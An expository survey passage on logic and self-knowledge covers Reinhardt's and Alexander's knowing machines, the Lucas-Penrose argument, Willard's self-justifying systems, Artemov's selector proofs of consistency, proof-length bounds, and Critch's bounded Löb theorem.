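4. By Kleene's theorem, there is an e for which the two programs print exactly the same sentences. Such a program gets its own number, writes down the theory about that number, and prints what follows from it.
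5. Fix this e and let the machine know exactly what follows from Tₑ. Program e prints just those sentences, so the equivalences in Tₑ are true. The machine knows them because they are axioms of Tₑ.

This machine is factive too. The other axioms of Tₑ are also true of it, and it knows only what follows from Tₑ, so it knows only truths. A reader of this argument can see that, but by the impossibility proof the machine cannot know it. One obstacle is that the argument uses a notion of truth for all the machine's sentences, which the machine's own language cannot define, by Tarski's theorem.

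Knowing its own program severely limits what else a machine can know about itself. Alexander (2018), in *A machine that knows its own code*, gives a fuller version in which the machine also knows that its knowledge is closed under implication and that whenever it knows something, it knows that it knows it. Its knowledge then meets the three conditions behind Löb's theorem, and knowing the program supplies the self-referential sentence the proof needs. So the machine knows K(φ) → φ only when it already knows φ. And just as PA never proves that a sentence has no proof in PA, there is no sentence that the machine knows it does not know.

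### Knowing another machine

Perhaps a second machine could certify a machine that cannot certify itself. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) addresses this possibility using ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. A descending sequence of ordinals always stops after finitely many steps, however high it starts.

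Programs can serve as names for ordinals. A program that stops without printing anything names 0. If everything a program prints is itself a name, the program names the smallest ordinal above all the ordinals whose names it prints. So a program that prints only the text of the program for 0 names 1, a program that prints only the text of that one names 2, and an endless loop that prints the whole series names ω. An agent's rank is the smallest ordinal above all those named by programs that the agent knows are names.

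Suppose agent A knows that agent B is factive, and A also knows a program n that prints exactly the names B knows. Since B is factive, A can infer that everything n prints is a name, and so that n is a name too. n names the smallest ordinal above all those B has names for, which is B's rank. A therefore knows a name for B's rank, so A's rank is higher.

In Alexander's terminology, agent A "totally endorses" agent B if A knows that B is truthful and knows, for every property, a program that lists the things B knows to have that property. A's ordinal rank must then be higher than B's, so no agent can totally endorse itself. This is Reinhardt's impossibility result, reached without any self-referential sentence. The agents' language does not even have addition or multiplication. Two agents also cannot totally endorse each other, and a chain in which each agent totally endorses the next must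 end.

Knowing a machine's program is less restricted than also knowing that the machine is factive, meaning that everything it knows is true. Alexander's earlier paper describes an infinite family of machines that all know their own and one another's exact programs. Each machine knows that another is factive only if the other is below it in an ordering with no infinite descent.

Alexander proposes rank as a measure of intelligence and argues that a machine must rank below its designer, because the designer presumably knows the machine's program and knows that it believes no mathematical falsehoods. Alexander notes that two designers could avoid this limit if each wrote half of the program and kept it secret from the other. I find the argument weak as a guide to real machines because rank doesn't measure speed. A designer could build a machine that proves the same theorems a million times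 faster without raising its rank. The designer might also have tested the machine's reliability without proving it.

### Do minds escape the limit?

Lucas rejected Benacerraf's reply. In *Satan stultified*, Lucas (2003), first published in 1968, presents the argument as a challenge. The mechanist, who holds that Lucas is a machine, has to say which one. By claiming that this machine matches Lucas, the mechanist grants that it is consistent, and Lucas then points to its Gödel sentence, which is true but which the machine cannot prove. In Lucas's view, a mechanist who refuses to name a machine holds an empty position. The position is also incoherent, he argues, because it maintains that Lucas is some machine even though he can show, for each particular machine, that he is not that one.

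The charge of incoherence assumes that Lucas can rule out every machine, including those whose consistency is hard to determine. Koellner's example is PA with the Riemann hypothesis added. This system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, so determining whether it is consistent would also settle the hypothesis. No machine can settle every question of this kind, so assuming that an idealised mind can do so assumes what Lucas wants to prove. If Lucas instead relies on the mechanist's premise that the machine is consistent, he knows only that if he is that machine, its Gödel sentence is true.

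The physicist Roger Penrose found a way to exploit that supposition in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, considers this much better than the earlier versions and reconstructs it along these lines:

1. Suppose that Ann's reasoning is equivalent to a formal system F, and consider what she can know on that supposition.
2. Ann knows that her reasoning is sound, so she knows that F is sound. The larger system F′, which adds to F the statement that Ann is F, is then sound as well.
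3. She can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
5. But Ann, reasoning on the supposition that she is F, has exactly the resources of F′, which is a contradiction.

Ann does not have to examine F to determine whether it is sound, a step that caused problems for Lucas's version. The argument shows only that Ann cannot know that she is F. Chalmers points out that this would still be striking, because it seems to rule out using brain science to discover which system one is.

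Chalmers rejects the second step, in which Ann knows that she is sound. Let B(φ), a predicate of codes, mean that Ann believes φ beyond doubt. If B satisfies necessitation, closure and introspection, then Gödel's second theorem applies to B as it does to provability, and if Ann believes that she is consistent, she is inconsistent. This holds whether or not she is a machine. Assuming that she knows she is sound already leads to a contradiction, so the contradiction in Penrose's argument is no evidence that she is not a machine.

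Carlson's machine knows that it is factive, but it is not a counterexample to Chalmers, because its K is an operator and it therefore has no sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence". People can form such sentences, so Carlson's theorem gives little reason to think that they can also know they are factive.

Attempts to make Penrose's argument fully precise have run into the same paradoxes. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, Shapiro finds that the argument seems to need unrestricted truth and knowability predicates, which make its premises inconsistent. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reaches a similar conclusion about any straightforward formalisation. It also constructs a consistent theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but only because of a pathological feature of that theory.

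Schwarz argues in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* that even a mind that is not a machine could not know itself to be consistent, as long as it is aware of what it believes. Schwarz considers the set of everything that follows in PA from a person's beliefs. If that set is consistent, it does not contain the arithmetical sentence expressing that the beliefs are consistent. As a commenter pointed out and Schwarz acknowledged, someone can believe in ordinary words that their mathematical beliefs are consistent without believing that arithmetical sentence. The argument therefore does not rule out an everyday confidence in one's own consistency, but Lucas and Penrose need a claim of consistency that can serve as a premise in a proof.

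*Provability of Consistency* (2026) disputes a different premise, that a formal system cannot verify its own consistency. It argues that PA can do so in a suitable sense.

None of these replies proves that minds are machines. In 1951, Gödel himself concluded only that either no machine matches the idealised mathematical mind, or there are arithmetical questions that mind can never settle. Reinhardt derived this disjunction from explicit axioms for knowledge and truth. Koellner concludes that these axioms alone cannot establish the first alternative, because the weak thesis is consistent with them.

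### What the idealisation leaves out

A knowing machine has no time limit, so K(φ) is true if its program ever prints φ, whether in the first second or after 10¹⁰⁰ years. Koellner remarks that most logical truths have more symbols than the observable universe has particles, yet the idealised mind knows them all. A real person proves only finitely many theorems in a lifetime, and a trivial program could print any finite list, so nobody's actual output could show that they are not a machine.

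Alexander describes how one might get from a real agent to an ideal one by ordering the real agent to state every fact it knows in the chosen language, cutting off its senses, and waiting forever. Even a cooperative agent might state A and A → B but run out of memory before stating B.

The impossibility proof still holds despite most of these complications. It needs one self-referential sentence, one instance of factivity, one instance of the equivalence between K and the program, and a few steps of logic. The commenter on Schwarz's essay estimates that such a sentence would take half a dozen to a dozen lines in a notation for strings. A bounded agent that accepts both principles and can follow a proof of a few pages therefore faces the same difficulty as an ideal one.

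The constructions apply less well to bounded agents. Alexander's machine knows that K(φ) holds exactly if program e prints φ at some point, but not when. A bounded agent usually wants to know whether it will reach φ in the time it has. But it does not have to rely on proof alone. Shapiro (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, notes that the theorem prevents an idealised person from proving that they are a particular machine, but they might still have very good inductive evidence for it. For instance, an engineer could show a program its source file, and the program could check whether the file predicts its answers.

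## Formal systems that prove their own consistency

Gödel's second theorem applies to systems that have enough arithmetic and that express their consistency in a single sentence of the usual form. Dan Willard avoided it by weakening the arithmetic, and Sergei Artemov by replacing the single sentence with an infinite series. Neither disputes the theorem. Gödel himself remarked in 1931 that it did not contradict Hilbert's standpoint, since there might be finite proofs that the systems it covered could not express.

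### The "I am consistent" axiom

Adding one axiom is enough to give a system a one-line proof of its own consistency. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence equivalent to the claim that no contradiction follows from the system's axioms together with that sentence. Once the sentence is an axiom, the enlarged system can prove its consistency by citing it. But if the original system was PA, the enlarged one still meets the conditions of Gödel's theorem, so it is inconsistent and the new axiom is false. Willard (2013), in *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems*, notes that Kleene discussed how to write such axioms and recognized that they could make a system inconsistent. Since 1993 Willard has looked for systems weak enough for the axiom to be true.

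In the systems that come closest to ordinary arithmetic, the main thing to go is the assumption that every two numbers have a product. Willard's language has symbols for subtraction, division, maximum, logarithms, roots and counting the 1s in a binary numeral. None of these operations gives a result larger than its largest input. The version described here also keeps addition and doubling, while others do without them. There is no symbol for multiplication. Instead, Willard defines it as a relation between three numbers, using division that rounds down. For x and y above zero, z is the product of x and y if

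z ÷ x = y and (z − 1) ÷ x < y.

If division rounds down, 42 is the product of 6 and 7 because 42 ÷ 6 is 7 and 41 ÷ 6 is 6. The second condition excludes 43, because 43 ÷ 6 and 42 ÷ 6 are both 7.

With this definition, the system can prove that multiplication is commutative, and for any two particular numbers it can prove what their product is. But it cannot prove the general statement that every pair of numbers has a product.

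### Why growth matters

*How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Willard, 2020) explains why this omission helps by comparing two sequences that start from 2. Doubling n times gives 2ⁿ⁺¹, which has about n binary digits, while squaring n times gives 2^(2ⁿ), which has about 2ⁿ. In both cases, it takes about n steps to prove that the number exists.

Gödel's argument requires the system to reason about numbers that code its own proofs. If the system can square any number, a proof of n steps can show that a number with 2ⁿ digits exists, which is enough digits to code the proof itself. With doubling alone, the number has about n digits, too few to code even the n steps that define it. Sentences can still refer to themselves, as the consistency axiom does, but the rest of Gödel's argument fails. This is only the intuition behind Willard's full proof, which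 was published in 2005 and is much longer.

A bounded agent would have little use for the numbers it loses, because they are so large. After a hundred squarings, the result has about 10³⁰ binary digits, more than any computer could store. Such systems keep most of the arithmetic that computers actually do. Willard shows that they can prove that floating-point multiplication, which rounds its result to a limited number of digits, always has a result. They can also prove that the left and right halves of an exact product's digits always exist as separate numbers.

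In other respects the system is surprisingly strong. Willard builds it on top of another theory, which can be PA. The system has an axiom for each sentence Φ of the form "all numbers have property F", where a computation can check whether a given number has F. The axiom is that if some number codes a PA proof of Φ, then Φ. The system therefore proves every theorem of this form that PA proves, and some that PA cannot. For example, it proves that PA is consistent, because the axiom amounts to that statement when Φ is 0 = 1, a trivial case of the form.

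The final axiom states that the system itself is consistent, meaning that no sentence of this form has both a proof and a refutation. Willard proved that the whole system is consistent if the axioms of the underlying theory are true.

### A narrow margin

The consistency axiom covers proofs by semantic tableaux, but not every kind of proof. A tableau proof starts from the negation of the desired conclusion and breaks it and the axioms into simpler parts, branching at every "or", until each branch contains a contradiction. Tableaux have no rule of modus ponens, which derives ψ from φ and φ → ψ. In ordinary proofs, this rule allows a lemma to be proved once and reused. The two methods yield the same theorems from the same axioms, but tableau proofs can be far longer.

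Willard can extend the axiom to tableau proofs that reuse lemmas beginning with only "for all" or only "there is". If the proofs may also reuse lemmas of the form "for every x there is a y", the system becomes inconsistent. Let Gᵢ be the operation of multiplying a number by 2^(2ⁱ). Applying Gᵢ twice is the same as applying Gᵢ₊₁ once, so the lemma that Gᵢ has a result for every number leads in a few steps to the same lemma for Gᵢ₊₁. After n such lemmas, the system has proved that 2^(2ⁿ) exists. It thus regains the growth of repeated squaring, although no axiom mentions multiplication as a function.

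Tableaux prove every instance of the law of excluded middle, φ ∨ ¬φ, and for most systems it would make no difference to add all of these as logical axioms. But adding them to Willard's systems would stop those systems from consistently proving their own consistency. A proof of ψ could then start by branching into φ and ¬φ, with a proof of φ → ψ under the first and a proof of φ under the second. Its length would be about the sum of the lengths of those two proofs, just as with modus ponens. The consistency axiom would have to cover these shorter proofs as well, and Gödel's argument would apply again.

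A system that proves its own consistency can include more arithmetic if it uses more restricted proof methods, but only within limits. Pavel Pudlák, Robert Solovay and others showed that no natural system that proves every number has a successor can prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs. Some of Willard's systems do prove their own consistency for ordinary proofs, but they cannot prove that every number has a successor. Another version restores multiplication as a function, but uses a kind of proof that can be exponentially longer than a tableau.

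### What the axiom gives an agent

An agent that reasons in one of these systems can use its consistency as a premise. Once it has proved that all numbers have a certain property, it can conclude that there is no tableau proof that some number lacks it, and stop looking for one. If the agent uses ordinary proofs to save time, the consistency axiom does not cover them. Ordinary proofs are also consistent, since they yield the same theorems as tableau proofs, but the agent cannot prove this in the system.

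Willard also describes versions with a limited reflection principle. For any sentence of the form "some number has this checkable property" (for example, that a certain program eventually stops), the system proves that if the sentence has a proof of the permitted kind, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA can do this only for sentences it already proves. Löb's argument requires a system to show that proofs of φ → ψ and φ combine into a proof of ψ, which a system restricted to tableaux cannot do in general.

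For sentences that begin with "for all u", the principle is weaker and yields the conclusion only for u smaller than the square root of some number. Every number is smaller than the square root of some number, but the system cannot prove this because it cannot prove that every number has a square. Willard showed that the unrestricted principle cannot hold for all sentences of the form "all numbers have property F".

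An agent could use this form of self-trust, but its proof of its own consistency is no evidence that it is consistent, since the proof only cites an axiom. Chow (2018) remarks in *The Consistency of Arithmetic* that someone who doubted such a system would hardly be reassured by its endorsement of itself. The evidence comes from Willard's proof outside the system, which relies on the truth of the underlying theory. PA can prove that if PA is consistent, so is Willard's system built on PA, but it cannot prove that PA is consistent. An agent with the axiom would be right about itself because its designer had chosen the axioms carefully. Willard suspects that people similarly have an instinctive confidence in their own consistency, which motivates them to think at all.

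### One sentence or infinitely many

Artemov leaves PA unchanged and asks what "PA is consistent" means. The usual formal version is ¬□⊥, also written Con(PA):

∀x ¬Prf(x, ⌜0 = 1⌝).

One can instead express consistency as an infinite series of sentences, one for each numeral: 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, and so on. If PA is consistent, it proves every sentence in the series, because it can check any particular number. Adding them all as axioms would therefore not make PA stronger, whereas adding Con(PA) would.

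The difference comes from nonstandard numbers, as Artemov (2025) explains in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*. PA's axioms hold of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also of structures that add elements larger than all of these. In some of these structures Con(PA) is false, because an extra element c passes the formal test for coding a proof of 0 = 1. No actual proof corresponds to c, since the code of an actual proof is an ordinary number. But PA cannot restrict "for all x" to the ordinary numbers, so in such a structure it covers c too.

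Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, argues that the series is closer to what Hilbert wanted. Hilbert described a consistency proof as an operation that transforms any given derivation into a special form, together with a proof that the operation always succeeds and that derivations of this form cannot end in a contradiction. Artemov generalises this to what he calls a selector proof. For a series of sentences F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on, it has two parts:

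- a selector, which is a computable function s that takes any n and produces a PA proof of F(n);
- a verifier, which is a single PA proof that the selector always works: ∀x Prf(s(x), ⌜F(x)⌝).

Mathematicians already rely on such proofs, usually without saying so. Complete induction is the principle that if each number has a property whenever all smaller numbers have it, then every number has it. PA has no single sentence that states this for all properties, but textbooks give a recipe that turns any formula into a PA proof of the principle for that formula. Artemov argues that anyone who counts this as a proof in PA should also accept a selector proof of consistency. The analogy is imperfect because consistency, unlike complete induction, can be stated in an obvious single sentence, and Artemov has to argue that this sentence is the wrong one.

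### Two selector proofs of consistency

Artemov's simpler example, PA^ω, is the union of an infinite sequence of theories. The first is PA, and each later theory extends the previous one with an axiom stating that the previous one is consistent. Any derivation in PA^ω uses only finitely many axioms, so it belongs to the nth theory for some n. The consistency of that theory is an axiom of the next one, so PA^ω can prove that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. The same method works for every derivation, and PA can verify that it does. By Gödel's theorem, PA^ω still cannot prove the sentence Con(PA^ω).

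PA has no consistency axioms to draw on, so the proof for PA uses partial truth predicates instead. Given a derivation D, the selector builds a PA proof along these lines, as *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov's 2026 survey, describes:

1. Find a level n such that no formula in D is more complex than level n.
2. Write down the truth predicate Trₙ, and prove that the axioms used in D satisfy it and that the rules of inference preserve it.
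3. Conclude, line by line, that every formula in D satisfies Trₙ.
4. Prove that 0 = 1 does not satisfy Trₙ, so it does not occur in D.

Each of these steps is mechanical, and PA can verify that the procedure always produces a correct proof.

The proofs do not combine into one proof of Con(PA), because higher levels of complexity need more and more of PA's induction axioms. Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, calls a selector proof compact if a single finite part of PA is enough for all the individual proofs. For any given finite part of its axioms, PA can prove that whatever follows from that part is true. A compact selector proof of consistency would therefore let PA prove Con(PA), so Gödel's theorem rules out compact proofs but not non-compact ones.

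Artemov concludes that the popular thesis that no system can formalise a proof of its own consistency is false. In the 2026 survey he adds that this removes a supposed barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and AI. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) credits Artemov with partly vindicating Hilbert's programme.

### How little a selector proof requires

There is an exact criterion for when such proofs exist. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, derives it and credits it to Ignjatović. A theory T has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when T proves

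Con(T) → Con(W).

Suppose T does prove this, and take any number x. If x does not code a W-proof of 0 = 1, T can prove that by direct computation. If x does code one, then W is inconsistent, so T is inconsistent too and proves everything, including the false statement that x does not code such a proof. T has the required proof in either case, and this argument can be formalized in T.

Conversely, suppose T has a selector proof. If T is consistent, every claim it proves about whether a particular number codes a W-proof is true, because T could refute a false claim by computation. So no number codes a W-proof of 0 = 1, and W is consistent.

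If W is T itself, the condition is "if T is consistent, then T is consistent", which every theory proves. The existence of a selector proof of T's consistency is therefore no evidence that T is consistent.

Logicians had raised a similar worry soon after Artemov first posted the proof. Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, gave a stark example, crediting Albert Visser with much of the technical background. A fragment of PA proves that the theory PA + "0 = 1" proves every sentence in its own consistency series. Artemov (2019), in a reply of the same title, objected that Heck had picked out a notion that the original paper rejected, one that requires only a proof that each sentence in the series has some proof, with no explicit selector. Heck answered that the paper had rejected this notion only for assuming that PA is sound, which the new argument did not assume.

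Requiring an explicit selector does not by itself remove the difficulty, because one can turn the argument by cases into a selector. Given x, this selector checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If x does not, the selector writes out the check as a proof of that fact. If x does, the selector extends the proof of 0 = 1 to derive the false statement that x codes no such proof. PA can verify that this always works. Artemov agrees that the selector fits the formal definition but rejects it as a proof of consistency, because it would provide a fake proof even if x did code a contradiction. A genuine selector must also correspond to a sound informal argument.

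*Provability of Consistency* defends this extra requirement by pointing out that the traditional view needs one too. PA proves its consistency in Rosser's sense, but logicians set that result aside because Rosser's formula does not express what they mean by consistency. This reply is fair, but the distinction depends on human judgement. An agent that only checks mechanically that the selector and verifier are correct will accept the fake one as well.

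### The charge of vacuity

Artemov explains what a proof of PA's consistency in PA achieves, given that an inconsistent theory would also prove its own consistency. He divides the proof into two parts. The informal argument about truth predicates is the part that should persuade a mathematician. Formalising it in PA shows that the argument uses no assumption from outside PA, and produces a single finite object to check, so nobody has to take infinitely many derivations on trust.

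This answers the charge for someone who already accepts PA. On the traditional view, that person needs a stronger theory to prove PA consistent, then a still stronger one for that theory, and so on. Artemov's proof requires nothing beyond PA, which he calls the "trusted core". But he grants in the 2024 paper that the value of such a proof depends on how much one already trusts the theory. The proof uses PA's induction axioms at every level of complexity, so an agent that doubts those axioms gains nothing from it. Chow points out that every consistency proof must assume something. Gentzen's, for example, assumes a principle that PA cannot prove but one can examine on its own.

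Gadsby's criterion also clarifies the disagreement over what Gödel's theorem shows. For any property F that a computation can check, PA has a selector proof of the series F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on exactly when PA together with Con(PA) proves ∀x F(x). Anyone who takes a selector proof in PA to show that all numbers have F is therefore reasoning as if Con(PA) were an axiom. Without that step, one has only the individual sentences, each of which PA could already prove. If a selector proof counts as a proof of consistency, Artemov is right that the popular thesis goes beyond what Gödel proved. But such a proof does not give PA a general statement of its consistency that it could use in further proofs.

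For this reason the series is of little practical use to an agent. The agent can check whether a particular derivation ends in 0 = 1 by looking at the last line. It would be more useful to know that no future derivation will end that way, for example before the agent commits to acting on the results. The verifier guarantees only that, for each derivation, PA has a proof that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1, and this would be true even if PA were inconsistent.

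The agent also cannot use selector proofs to certify a stronger successor that accepts Con(PA) as an axiom. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire each noticed that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA). If it had one, by Gadsby's criterion PA + Con(PA) would prove its own consistency in the usual sense, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem. Gadsby shows that adding a second layer of selectors to prove that the first layer's proofs exist does not help either.

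## Self-reference when proofs have a length limit

PA proves every sentence in Artemov's consistency series, but a bounded agent can use such a proof only if it is short enough to write down. Since the late 1970s, logicians have studied how long the shortest proof of a self-referential statement has to be. Their theorems come closer to describing a real agent than any other theorems about self-knowledge, but most concern how proof length grows and leave out constants that could matter a great deal in practice.

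### Counting symbols

The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that counting lines would be misleading, because a three-line proof could have a first line too long for any computer to store. Proofs here use binary numerals, so writing the number n takes about log₂ n symbols, or 20 for one million.

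The sentence □ₖφ means that the system can prove φ in at most k symbols. The finite consistency statement Con(T, n) means that the theory T cannot prove a contradiction in at most n symbols.

With a length limit, a system can prove that some statements have no proof. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove that 2 + 2 = 5 has no proof at all, but for any particular k it can prove that there is no proof of k symbols or fewer, by checking every text up to that length. With an alphabet of 50 symbols and a limit of 100, a proof by this method would have to go through about 10¹⁷⁰ texts.

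A proof search can fail without there being a short proof that it fails. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) stress in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that even when a system can prove that φ has no proof of k symbols, that proof may itself need more than k symbols.

### The cost of proving one's own finite consistency

In 1979 Harvey Friedman asked how long the shortest proof of Con(T, n) in T itself must be. For the usual theories, Friedman proved a lower bound of n^ε, where ε is a positive number that depends on T, and in 1986 Pudlák proved an upper bound polynomial in n. The length therefore doesn't grow faster than every polynomial, although the analogy with Gödel's second theorem might suggest that it would. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2017) recounts this history.

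The lower bound adapts Gödel's argument. Let δ(n) be a sentence equivalent to "δ(n) has no T-proof of n symbols or fewer".

1. Suppose δ(n) had such a proof. T could check the proof and so prove that it exists, which refutes δ(n). T would then be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, δ(n) is true, and every proof of it has more than n symbols.
2. T can carry out most of this argument itself. It can show that an n-symbol proof of δ(n) would lead to a contradiction of some greater length, say n³ symbols. This gives T a short proof that Con(T, n³) implies δ(n).
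3. If Con(T, n³) had a proof much shorter than n symbols, T could add the short proof from step 2 and obtain a proof of δ(n) with fewer than n symbols, which is impossible.

In this example, a proof of Con(T, m) needs at least about m^(1/3) symbols. The exponent depends on how efficiently T can verify its own proofs. Pudlák later raised the bound to a constant times n/log² n for proof systems in which one can name an object after proving that it exists and then use that name.

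Friedman's bound also implies Gödel's theorem. If T proved its own consistency, it could derive Con(T, n) by substituting n into the general statement. For large n, this would take only about log n symbols, fewer than the n^ε that the bound requires.

The upper bound uses partial truth predicates, as Artemov's selector does, but here a single proof covers every derivation of up to n symbols, while the selector handles one derivation at a time. One truth predicate suffices because a derivation of that length contains only formulas of limited complexity. Most of the work is showing that the truth predicate and the proofs about it grow only polynomially with n. Pudlák showed this for several theories, including PA and standard set theory. For theories with finitely many axioms that can code finite sequences, the naming rule lowers the bound to a constant times n.

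Even with a steep polynomial bound, the proof is much shorter than one that checks every text. If the bound were n⁵, Con(T, 100) would have a proof of 10¹⁰ symbols, about ten gigabytes, while checking every text would take more than 10¹⁷⁰ symbols. The agent does not have to search for the shorter proof either. *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025) cites Pudlák's result that an algorithm can write out these proofs in polynomial time, and that a weak fragment of arithmetic can verify that the algorithm always works.

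Like the self-consistency proofs of Willard and Artemov, these proofs are not independent evidence that T is consistent, but they are useful to an agent that already accepts T and wants a general statement about its future proofs. If the bound is linear, an agent with room for K symbols can prove in advance that none of its proofs of length up to some fixed fraction of K will end in a contradiction.

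Some weaker systems do not have such short proofs of their own soundness. Pudlák (2020), in *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories*, considers systems for propositional logic, whose formulas combine true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". For each formula φ and each length, a propositional formula can express that if a text of that length is a proof of φ in a given system, then φ is true. Extended Frege, a strong system, has polynomial-length proofs of these formulas for its own proofs. Resolution, a much weaker system that underlies many automated solvers, does not in general, even when φ is a tautology.

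### Vouching for a stronger theory

If T proves that a theory S is consistent, then T can prove Con(S, n) in about log n symbols by substitution. Proving such statements is harder when S is stronger than T. PA can prove each true statement Con(PA + Con(PA), n) by checking every text of up to n symbols, though it cannot prove that the check will succeed for every n. It is unknown whether PA has proofs of these statements with length polynomial in n.

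Pudlák conjectures that it does not. In the general form of the conjecture, for every theory S there is a consistent theory T for which the S-proofs of Con(T, n) grow faster than any polynomial. A stronger form adds that any consistent T that proves the consistency of S will do. (Both assume that S and T contain a modest amount of arithmetic and that a computer can recognise their axioms in polynomial time.)

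One reason to place the limit at consistency is that short proofs for one added consistency axiom would yield short proofs for several. Suppose every theory T had polynomial-length proofs of Con(T + Con(T), n). Then T + Con(T) would have polynomial-length proofs of the corresponding statements about the next theory, obtained by adding the consistency of T + Con(T) as an axiom. Pudlák shows that T would then have polynomial-length proofs of such statements for any theory reached by repeating this step a fixed number of times. It would be surprising if T had such short proofs for theories so much stronger than itself.

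Proving the conjecture would also prove that P differs from NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. One problem in NP is whether T has a proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols. Here, "polynomial" means polynomial in n. Such a proof is a certificate for "yes", but there is no obvious certificate for "no".

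If P equalled NP, every "no" answer to a problem in NP would have a short certificate, just as every "yes" answer does. A theory S could then include as axioms true statements of the form Con(T, n), each with its certificate encoded in extra clauses that don't change its meaning. A computer could quickly recognise these axioms by checking the certificates. For every consistent T, S would prove Con(T, n) in polynomial length, contrary to the conjecture. The conjecture therefore implies that P differs from NP, and also the stronger claim that some problems in NP have "no" answers without short certificates.

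This explains why nobody expects an easy proof. The conjecture was still open in April 2026, and *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories* (2026) used it as an assumption. For example, the paper shows that if PA has no polynomial-length proofs of Con(PA + Con(PA), n), then PA also has no polynomial-length proofs of Con(T, n) for any true extension T of PA that proves PA consistent.

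### Slow consistency

A theory can sometimes have short proofs that a strictly stronger theory is consistent up to a given proof length. Pavel Hrubeš constructed a true sentence, modelled on Rosser's, that a theory can't prove, even though the theory has proofs of length polynomial in n that adding the sentence produces no contradiction of up to n symbols. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) gives a more natural example, which uses a function that grows extraordinarily fast.

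The first function in the series adds 1 to a number, and each later function takes n and applies the previous function to it n + 1 times. For n = 3, the first three functions give 4, 7 and 63, and the fourth gives a number far too long to write out. Logicians continue the series past all the finite stages, along the same ordinals that Gentzen used to prove PA consistent. The function at stage ε₀, F, has a value for every input, but PA cannot prove that it does.

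The slow consistency of PA is the statement that, for every x, if F(x) has a value, then the part of PA with induction only for formulas up to level x is consistent. Since F(x) always has a value, this statement is true for the same reason that PA is consistent. But PA cannot prove it, and adding it to PA as an axiom is not enough to prove the ordinary consistency statement, Con(PA). PA with slow consistency added is therefore strictly stronger than PA and strictly weaker than PA with Con(PA) added.

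Freund and Pakhomov showed that, for each n, PA has a proof of length polynomial in n that PA plus slow consistency has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols. A fragment of PA proves that this finite consistency statement holds if F(n) has a value. For each particular n, PA also has a polynomial-length proof that F(n) has a value, even though nobody could ever compute the value. Combining these proofs gives the finite consistency statement for n.

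The first step fails if one replaces slow consistency with Con(PA), so the method cannot refute Pudlák's conjecture. Slow consistency is also much weaker than Con(PA), since one has to iterate it ε₀ times, an infinite ordinal, to reach Con(PA).

### Löb's theorem with a budget

Löb's theorem, that a system proves □P → P only if it already proves P, places no limit on the length of proofs. Critch found a version for limited proofs. It concerns a statement p(k) about a number k, which also serves as the length limit. In its simplest form, the theorem is:

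If the system has a single proof that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k, then for some threshold K it also has a single proof that p(k) holds for all k > K.

The general version allows a computable function f(k) as the limit in place of k, provided that f grows fast enough compared with the cost of checking proofs. Löb's original argument treats three kinds of step as free. Here each has a price:

- Combining. If φ → χ has a proof of a symbols and φ has a proof of b symbols, then χ has a proof of a + b + c symbols, where c is a constant. Critch keeps c constant by letting proofs introduce abbreviations for long formulas.
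- Specialising. If "for all x, φ(x)" has a proof of N symbols, then φ(k) has a proof of about 2N + log₂ k symbols, plus a constant.
- Checking. If φ has a proof of k symbols, then □ₖφ has a proof of at most E(k) symbols. The function E depends on the proof system, and the system must be able to prove this fact about itself.

The proof needs two smaller budgets, s and m, that also grow with k. They must satisfy log k ≪ s, E(s) ≪ m and m ≪ k, where ≪ means "grows much more slowly than". For example, if checking a proof takes ten times as many symbols as the proof has, and k is 10¹², then log₂ k is about 40, and one can take s = 10⁶ and m = 10⁹.

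1. By a version of the diagonal lemma, there is a formula ψ for which the system proves ψ(k) ↔ (□ₛψ(k) → p(k)) for all k. This is one proof of fixed length, so specialising it to a particular k takes only about log k symbols.
2. Suppose that ψ(k) has a proof of s symbols. Combining it with line 1 gives a proof of □ₛψ(k) → p(k) that is only slightly longer.
3. By checking, □ₛψ(k) has a proof of at most E(s) symbols, which is less than m.
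4. Combining lines 2 and 3 gives a proof of p(k) with roughly s + m + log k symbols. For large k this is less than k, so □ₖp(k) holds.
5. By the theorem's assumption, p(k) follows.
6. Lines 2 to 5 show that □ₛψ(k) → p(k), which is equivalent to ψ(k). The system has now proved ψ(k) for all large k, in one proof of some fixed length N.
7. Specialising that proof to a particular k gives a proof of ψ(k) with about 2N + log k symbols. For large k this is less than s, so □ₛψ(k) holds.
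8. By line 6, p(k) follows.

Line 7 is the crucial step. We supposed in line 2 that ψ(k) has a proof within the small budget s, and the argument ends up supplying one. This is possible because the argument covers all large k at once, so its length does not grow with the budget, except that the numeral for k gets longer.

### Two programs that wait for each other

Critch's main example comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 2 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other does.

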